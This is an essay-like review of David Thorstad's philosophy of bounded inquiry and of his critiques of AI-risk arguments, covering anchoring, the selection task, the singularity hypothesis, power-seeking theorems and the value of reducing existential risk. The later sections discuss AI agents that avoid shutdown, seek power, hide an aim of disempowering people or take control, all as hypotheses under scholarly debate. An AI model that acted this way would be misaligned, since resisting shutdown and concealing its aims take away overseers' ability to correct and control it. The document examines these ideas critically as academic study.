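Someone who is asked what year George Washington was born might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move backwards as she recalls relevant facts. Psychologists call the starting value an anchor. People usually stop adjusting too soon, so their estimates are too close to the anchor.

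A hypothetical example shows how stopping too soon can be rational. Suppose an estimate starts at an anchor with an expected error of 20, each adjustment halves the error, and each unit of remaining error carries a penalty of 1.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost if a step costs 1 | Total cost if a step costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
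| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | **8.5** |
| 4 | 1.25 | **5.25** | 9.25 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 5.625 | 10.625 |

If a step is worth taking only when it removes more than 1 unit of error, four steps are best, because the fifth would remove only 0.625. If a step must remove more than 2 units, three are best. Either way the estimate stays biased towards the anchor, and removing the rest of the bias would take more effort than it is worth.

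If people work roughly like this, they should adjust less when delay is penalized more heavily and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants recruited online saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when he would leave. They could earn up to 100 points per trial, which the researchers converted into a small bonus. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither.

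The first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, gave no anchor, so the researchers inferred one from the pattern of errors. In the second, with 43, the researchers asked participants before each prediction whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. Predictions averaged 12.06 minutes when that time was late and 10.03 when it was early. The table shows how much of the distance from the anchor to the correct answer people covered on average.

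| Condition | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor error costly | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Only error costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Only time costly | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The differences between conditions are better evidence than the overall size of the bias, because departure times were partly random and even a perfect forecaster would have underestimated the longest delays. Randomness doesn't explain why people adjusted less when they lost points for taking time, so the results support the claim that people respond to these penalties in the right direction. They are weaker evidence that people stop adjusting at the best point. When only time was penalized, accuracy earned nothing and participants would have earned the most by clicking at once, yet they still adjusted somewhat. Lieder and colleagues also note that, with only two levels of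 each penalty, they can't tell whether people adjust by degrees or switch between a fast and a slow mode.

Efficient adjustment also doesn't explain why people start where they do. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated it. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suggest that a number someone mentions in ordinary conversation is usually a clue to the answer. That would make it reasonable in general to start from such a number, though a wheel of fortune gives no clue. Some psychologists also doubt that adjustment explains the effect of anchors people are given, and propose instead that an anchor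 brings to mind information that agrees with it.

### The selection task

In the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, a participant sees four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. She has to choose the cards she needs to turn over to test this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical answer is the A and the 7.

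In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), Oaksford and Chater report figures that Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason collected in 1970. Only 4% of participants chose the A and the 7, while 46% chose the A and the 2, and 33% the A alone. Oaksford and Chater argue that participants are looking for the evidence that best distinguishes a world in which the rule holds from one in which letters and numbers are unrelated, rather than testing the rule as logicians would. The value of turning a card is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which of these two hypotheses is true.

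Suppose that vowels are on 10% of cards, that even numbers are on 10% of cards without vowels, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The 2 then has about a 53% chance of having a vowel on its back if the rule holds, and a 10% chance if letters and numbers are unrelated. For the 7, the chances are zero and 10%. The difference is much larger for the 2, so it is a better card to turn than the 7. The expected information gain is about 0.76 bits for the A, 0.16 for the 2, 0.05 for the 7 and zero for the K. People's choices roughly follow this order.

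The result depends on both features being rare. If vowels and even numbers each turned up half the time, the 7 would be more informative than the 2. Oaksford and Chater defend the assumption by arguing that the properties in everyday causal claims are usually rare. To find out whether tripe makes people ill, for example, most people don't ask everyone who feels well whether they have eaten it. But even numbers are not rare, so the defence has to be that participants apply a generally good habit to an unusual problem.

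Psychologists still disagree about whether this is what participants are doing. Khemlani (2018) reports in *50 years of the selection task* that Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird analysed 228 experiments and favoured a different theory, on which people intuitively pick cards that match the rule and pick possible counterexamples only when they deliberate. Oaksford and Chater had earlier replied to critics in *Optimal data selection* that a revised version of their model fits the data best and that people's choices are rational. If Ragni and his colleagues are right, the common choice may still be informative, but it would be harder to show that people make it for that reason, as Thorstad's theory requires of rational inquirers.

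### What the results do not vindicate

Even if both explanations succeed, they don't show that the resulting beliefs are rational. Thorstad's 2020 dissertation, also called *Inquiry under bounds*, proposed that blaming the theory is often better than blaming the agent. He had qualified this by the time of the book. In Part 5 of the Brains Blog series, he explains that he did not argue against the Standard Picture's requirements on attitudes. He now blames theorists for paying too little attention to inquiry, and blames attitudes rather than the people who have them.

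Thorstad's example is Fatima, a working mother with overdue bills and no idea how she will heat her house in winter. At the supermarket she picks the brand of beans she recognises and judges it the better value. She has seen the price and weight of each can, and they show that another brand is much cheaper per unit. Her belief goes against her evidence, so by ordinary standards it is irrational. But she could have avoided it only by using attention she needed for the heating problem. Thorstad thinks it would be misleading and uncharitable to dwell on the irrational belief.

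This vindication is modest, because a defender of the Standard Picture can accept everything Thorstad says about Fatima's inquiry and still insist that her belief about the beans is irrational.

### Avoiding clutter

A theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking should also explain why people ought not to clutter their minds with trivialities. Gilbert Harman proposed this principle in 1986 and used it to argue that people need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since most of it is of no use to them.

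Friedman developed the idea in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). As Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) explain in *In Defense of Clutter*, she calls a proposition junk for a person at a time if settling whether it is true would serve none of the person's interests at that time. Her principle is that people must not believe propositions that are junk for them. If that is right, good evidence alone does not make a belief permissible, because the believer's interests also matter.

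Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think this is too strong. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in whether your neighbour will take one, but the question crosses your mind while you are walking the dog. The answer is obvious, and there seems to be nothing wrong with accepting it. They suggest that any norm against clutter governs which questions people ask and consider. They make a similar point about Friedman's window counter, who loses her concentration when she looks at the crowd, before she forms a belief about it.

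Thorstad's derivation fits this suggestion. Harman gave three reasons to avoid clutter: forming useless beliefs wastes effort, storing them takes up memory, and having too many makes the useful ones harder to retrieve. For a consequentialist these are all bad consequences, so an inquiry that has them and brings little benefit is not the best available. Counting blades of grass is therefore irrational, even though a belief about the number of blades can be well supported.

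The umbrella case also shows why it matters that Thorstad counts knowledge as a good. If useless knowledge had no value, even a tiny effort would make accepting the answer worse than ignoring it. If it has a little value, that can justify the moment's thought needed to accept an obvious answer, but not an afternoon spent counting blades of grass.

### Is the standard too demanding?

In the Syndicate symposium on the book, Z Quanbeck objects that hardly anyone inquires in the best way available. If the welfare of all sentient creatures matters, people should presumably spend their time finding out how to do the most good rather than reading celebrity gossip. Cognitive limits excuse some failures, but they don't prevent people from choosing more important questions. So by Thorstad's standard most inquirers seem highly irrational, although he set out to show that they are often more rational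 than they look.

Quanbeck argues that the psychological evidence may show that anchoring produces fairly accurate estimates for little effort, or that it serves people's goals, but doesn't show that making those estimates was the best use of anyone's time. Quanbeck proposes that we recognise several important kinds of rationality. An inquiry could then be epistemically rational because it reliably leads to the truth, even if the person ought to have been doing something else.

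Thorstad distinguishes two complaints in his reply. One is that it is hard to work out what the theory permits. He answers that the same is true of any theory that tells people to do what they have most reason to do, and that people can often find good options even when they can't find the best one. A consequentialist could also treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that good inquiries count as fairly rational.

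The other complaint is that the theory demands too much personal sacrifice. Thorstad says that a consequentialist can accept the demands, change the theory to let people favour their own interests, or argue that it demands less than it seems to. He gives the last reply when discussing longtermists, who prioritise the far future and, in his view, overrate the importance of some of their inquiries. He adds that a theory of inquiry should forbid some trivial inquiries, though he isn't sure that gossip is one of them, since people enjoy it.

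Thorstad also thinks recognising more kinds of rationality could make things worse. Derek Parfit, the moral philosopher, ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. Thorstad would learn more if he did the same, so epistemic rationality might require it, but he would rather eat a good meal.

This reply answers the complaint about sacrifice better than the one about vindication. Thorstad could say that anchoring is the best way to answer a question that someone is already trying to answer. That is plausible and probably what the experiments can support. But it sets aside whether the question was worth asking, which his overall standard does not allow, and it comes close to the separate standard Quanbeck wants. Thorstad himself has not settled the role of maximising. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he says he plans to work on how, if at all, it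 can be rational not to maximise what matters.

### Do the costs of inquiry affect belief?

Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and many of his followers extend this to belief. On their view, a belief is rational if and only if a rational process produced it. Fatima's belief about the beans would then be rational, despite the evidence in front of her. Her heating bills are part of what made her process rational, so they would also help to make the belief rational.

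Thorstad avoids this by assessing the belief separately. In the same symposium, Jeremy Shipley gives a reason for the two assessments to differ. Blaming an innocent person might calm a mob, but the blame would still not be fitting, because only the guilty deserve it. Similarly, Shipley argues, belief is supposed to represent the world, so it is fitting only when the evidence supports it. Inquiry is an activity without this restriction, and all kinds of good can count in its favour.

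But Shipley thinks practical reasons can still affect how much evidence a belief needs, even if only evidence can support it. People rarely have evidence that rules out every doubt, so something has to determine how much is enough, and this threshold may vary with the purpose of the inquiry. Physicists can reasonably take it for granted that nature is uniform, because so much of their work depends on it, while participants in a seminar on scepticism may ask for more evidence. The threshold could also be higher when being wrong would be worse, as it seems to be for the traveller who must not miss her train.

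Thorstad replies that his theory is compatible with this proposal but does not depend on it. He mentions several objections others raised, including that high stakes affect whether people should rely on a claim, not whether they should believe it.

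## What does Thorstad object to in effective-altruist reasoning about AI risk?

Many people in the effective altruism movement are longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today. They therefore worry about existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and many longtermists think artificial intelligence is the largest part of it.

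Whether the evidence supports high estimates of AI risk is a separate question from whether effective altruists are right to devote so much inquiry to it, and whether they inquire well. Thorstad's papers on the singularity and on power-seeking are about the evidence, and someone who rejected his theory of inquiry, reason-responsive consequentialism, could accept every argument in them. His papers on the value of reducing risk and on the scope of longtermism are about how much is at stake, which affects which inquiries are worth pursuing, but they don't rely on that theory either. He connects his criticisms to inquiry in his reply to Quanbeck in the symposium on his book.

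### The singularity hypothesis

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes the singularity hypothesis to be that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky use this hypothesis to argue that AI poses an existential risk, because a system that improved so fast could take control before anyone had time to compete with it or respond.

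In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement is the design effort put into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, it cancels out the added effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With Bostrom's numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

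Thorstad expects recalcitrance to rise, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put more money and labour into research while research productivity fell eighteenfold. This is a problem for Bostrom, who infers falling recalcitrance from Moore's law by assuming that research effort was roughly constant.

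Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware faces physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips overheat if too much power goes through them. These are good reasons to doubt that growth could continue indefinitely, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could become dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would already be very large and limits on hardware need not limit software.

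He next argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reserves. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

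Finally, Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. David Chalmers, for example, proposes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. And some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

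Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answer Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to defend. They also defend strong growth, arguing that harder problems slow progress only if research effort fails to keep up, and that AI researchers, unlike human ones, can be copied. If better software means proportionately more AI research, progress accelerates as long as each doubling of total research to date more than doubles the software's efficiency. This holds even though each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Growth gradually slows if efficiency less than doubles.

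So the dispute depends on how many times efficiency doubles with each doubling of research, which researchers can try to estimate. One estimate that Davidson and his co-author take from earlier work has a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both outcomes. It is also uncertain whether more copies mean proportionately more research. A reader of the paper objected that different researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. The co-author replied that copies of an excellent researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to hire less and less able ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but answered that a large company staffed entirely by copies of one researcher would share all her blind spots. The hypothesis requires further copying to keep adding to research at that scale.

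Thorstad said in 2024 that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which looks too strong given how uncertain these estimates are. But he never denied that AI could improve quickly for a while. Adding a lot of AI labour once could double the speed of progress, even if returns to research are falling. For a sustained explosion, the speed would have to keep rising after the easier improvements were gone. Even if progress did get faster, we still wouldn't know what the resulting systems would try to do, or whether people could stop them.

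Thorstad says that without the singularity hypothesis, people who argue that AI is a serious risk have to explain how a system could take over when rivals have time to respond, how a less powerful system could cause a catastrophe, and why people should act now if the danger is far off. The last question is now easier to answer, because very capable systems could arrive soon even without an intelligence explosion.

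### Power-seeking

Joe Carlsmith argues for AI risk without assuming an intelligence explosion. He claims that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also claims that it will be much harder to give these agents the right goals than to build ones that merely look attractive to deploy, and that some with the wrong goals will seek power until humanity has permanently lost control. A common reason for expecting AI agents to seek power is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal.

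In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that this idea is much weaker than the one the argument needs. Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In a 2026 version of the paper, he credits the distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue to Dmitri Gallow and to a post on his own blog, *Reflective Altruism*.

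Several researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power. The best-known theorem is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in state A or state B. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does best by staying on. With ten states instead of two, shutdown would come first in only one case in eleven. In general, according to the theorem, whatever one's initial uncertainty about the rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the move that keeps more options open as favour the move that keeps fewer.

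Turner and colleagues define power as how well placed an agent is to achieve the goals it might have. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek power in this sense to save the whales or benefit humanity. The theorem also concerns avoiding shutdown, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about disempowering everyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

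Thorstad's most effective objection uses the same kind of counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. In the small example, if Dreamland has three states, it contains the highest reward in three-fifths of the arrangements. The reasoning meant to show that agents resist shutdown would then imply that most agents choose to count sheep forever. If they would, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all these states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will resist shutdown.

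Thorstad adds that it matters how an agent comes to have its values. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values a decent person places on these options would favour a crime, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because their actual values weren't assigned at random. Designers don't pick an AI system's rewards at random either.

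In a 2022 reply, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most settings would produce agents that seek power. This is worrying only if designers can't reliably choose one of the few safe settings, and there are reasons to think they might not be able to. People often reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. A system can also learn a goal that matches theirs in training but not elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests.

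Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will be bad enough in systems with much greater understanding. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad himself mentions the worry that a system aiming to disempower people would have good reason to hide that aim.

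Caring about people is also not enough if an agent cares more about something else. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that divides resources among regions of the universe, and proved that it will take resources from a region it cares about if it can gain enough elsewhere. In 2024 Thorstad replied that designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, and that moral philosophers have long studied ways to rule out terrible trade-offs. But this reply works only if designers can reliably put such values into a system, which Carlsmith doubts.

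In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a more moderate conclusion. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. The theorems therefore justify neither a high nor a low estimate of risk, and Thorstad's arguments leave open how likely training is to go badly wrong.

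### The value of reducing risk

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that existential risk is high and asks how valuable it would be to reduce it. His simplest model, taken from Ord, assumes that humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction every century, that each century we survive has the same value *v*, and that nothing after extinction has value. If we survive this century, we get *v* for it, an expected (1 − *r*)*v* for the next, (1 − *r*)²*v* for the one after, and so on, which adds up to *v*/*r*.

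Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the expected gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of the action does not depend on the level of risk. Let *v* be 1 and *f* be 0.1. If risk is 20%, the action lowers it to 18%, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5, a gain of 0.1. If risk is 2%, the action lowers it to 1.8%. This reduction is a tenth as large, but the future is worth 50, so the gain is again 0.1. Higher risk makes the action more likely to save us this century, but it also makes us more likely to die out soon afterwards.

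It may be easier to reduce a large risk by a tenth than a small one, so we might compare equal reductions in percentage points instead. That comparison is worse for those who think risk is high. If *v* is the value of this century, removing one percentage point gains 0.05*v* when risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. If the value of each century grows, with the second worth 2*v* and the third 3*v*, cutting risk by a tenth gains 0.5*v* when risk is 20% and 5*v* when it is 2%. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad concludes that, unless more is said, people who make alarming predictions to show that reducing risk is astronomically important are helping their opponents.

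Reducing existential risk can still be important given this result. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its level would be worth a tenth of a century of human life, which is far more than almost any charity could achieve. But tiny reductions would no longer outweigh everything else. Cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

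Longtermists can reply that risk is not constant. Ord and others believe that we live in a "time of perils", in which new technology has made us dangerous to ourselves, and that risk will fall permanently if we get through it. The table, from the same paper, shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk on this view, assuming a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period and *v* = 1.

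| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk can be extremely valuable if the dangerous period is short and nearly complete safety follows. Under those conditions, the usual view that larger threats deserve more effort also holds again. For example, suppose the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 times the value of one century if the risk is now 20%, but only about twice that value if it is now 2%.

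Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but gives few details of how. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry longtermists most come from technology. Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

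The strongest case for a time of perils involves AI. Bostrom suggests that a single AI-run authority could manage all other existential risks. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside because assessing it would raise questions about AI that are too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, since many longtermists think AI is both the greatest danger and the most likely way out of danger. *Against the singularity hypothesis* partly answers Bostrom, because a single system is less likely to gain control if AI improves gradually. But AI could also make the world safer without ruling it. Defenders of the time of perils still have to show that AI would keep risk very low for thousands of years, since even a 1% risk per century afterwards reduces the value in the table to 1.6 or less.

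In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad makes a related complaint about other longtermists' calculations. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he claims that leading models omit morally relevant quantities and so overstate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

### How longtermists inquire

In his reply to Quanbeck, published by Syndicate, Thorstad writes that when he joined Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020, young longtermists there thought it overwhelmingly important to work out the best course for humanity's future and deeply regretted time they spent on anything else. People justified business-class flights and city-centre offices by saying they made researchers more productive. Some argued that even trivial choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, should depend mainly on their effects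 on the far future. Thorstad hopes his work will persuade some longtermists to change which inquiries they pursue and how much of their lives they give to them.

Thorstad's criticism of the breakfast rule draws on *The scope of longtermism*, where he argues that the best option for the long-term future is the best overall in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Riley Harris, in *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, lists three reasons: the effects of most actions may fade quickly, people often can't predict the effects that last, and they may be unaware of the options that would do most for the far future. This argument fits Thorstad's interest in bounded agents, but one can accept it without accepting his theory of rational inquiry.

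A longtermist might answer that anyone with money to spare can always give it to a project such as tracking dangerous asteroids, where the long-term benefit is fairly clear. If so, longtermism could apply to many decisions about giving, even if it doesn't apply to everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast. Thorstad would then have to argue that the benefit is too small to outweigh what the same money could do for people alive now, which returns to the dispute about the value of reducing risk.

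His complaint about longtermists' inquiries also depends on that dispute. According to reason-responsive consequentialism, important questions deserve more thought, so if longtermists were right about the stakes, the theory would justify much of the effort he criticises, perhaps including the offices. Anyone who thinks people should spend less time on less important questions could make the same complaint without the theory.

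Thorstad also thinks the more people do in response to a claim, the stronger the evidence for it should be. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad cites an international summit, a Californian bill and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. Thorstad says so much concern needs a strong argument behind it. Defenders can reply that a modest chance of a catastrophe is enough to justify precautions and further research. That is a good reason to investigate AI risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

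In a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad still argued for concentrating on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism rather than on speculative scenarios about the far future. The strength of this case depends partly on how speculative those scenarios are. In his reply to Quanbeck, his evidence about how longtermists conduct their research consists mainly of his memories of one institute, which are too little to judge a whole movement by.
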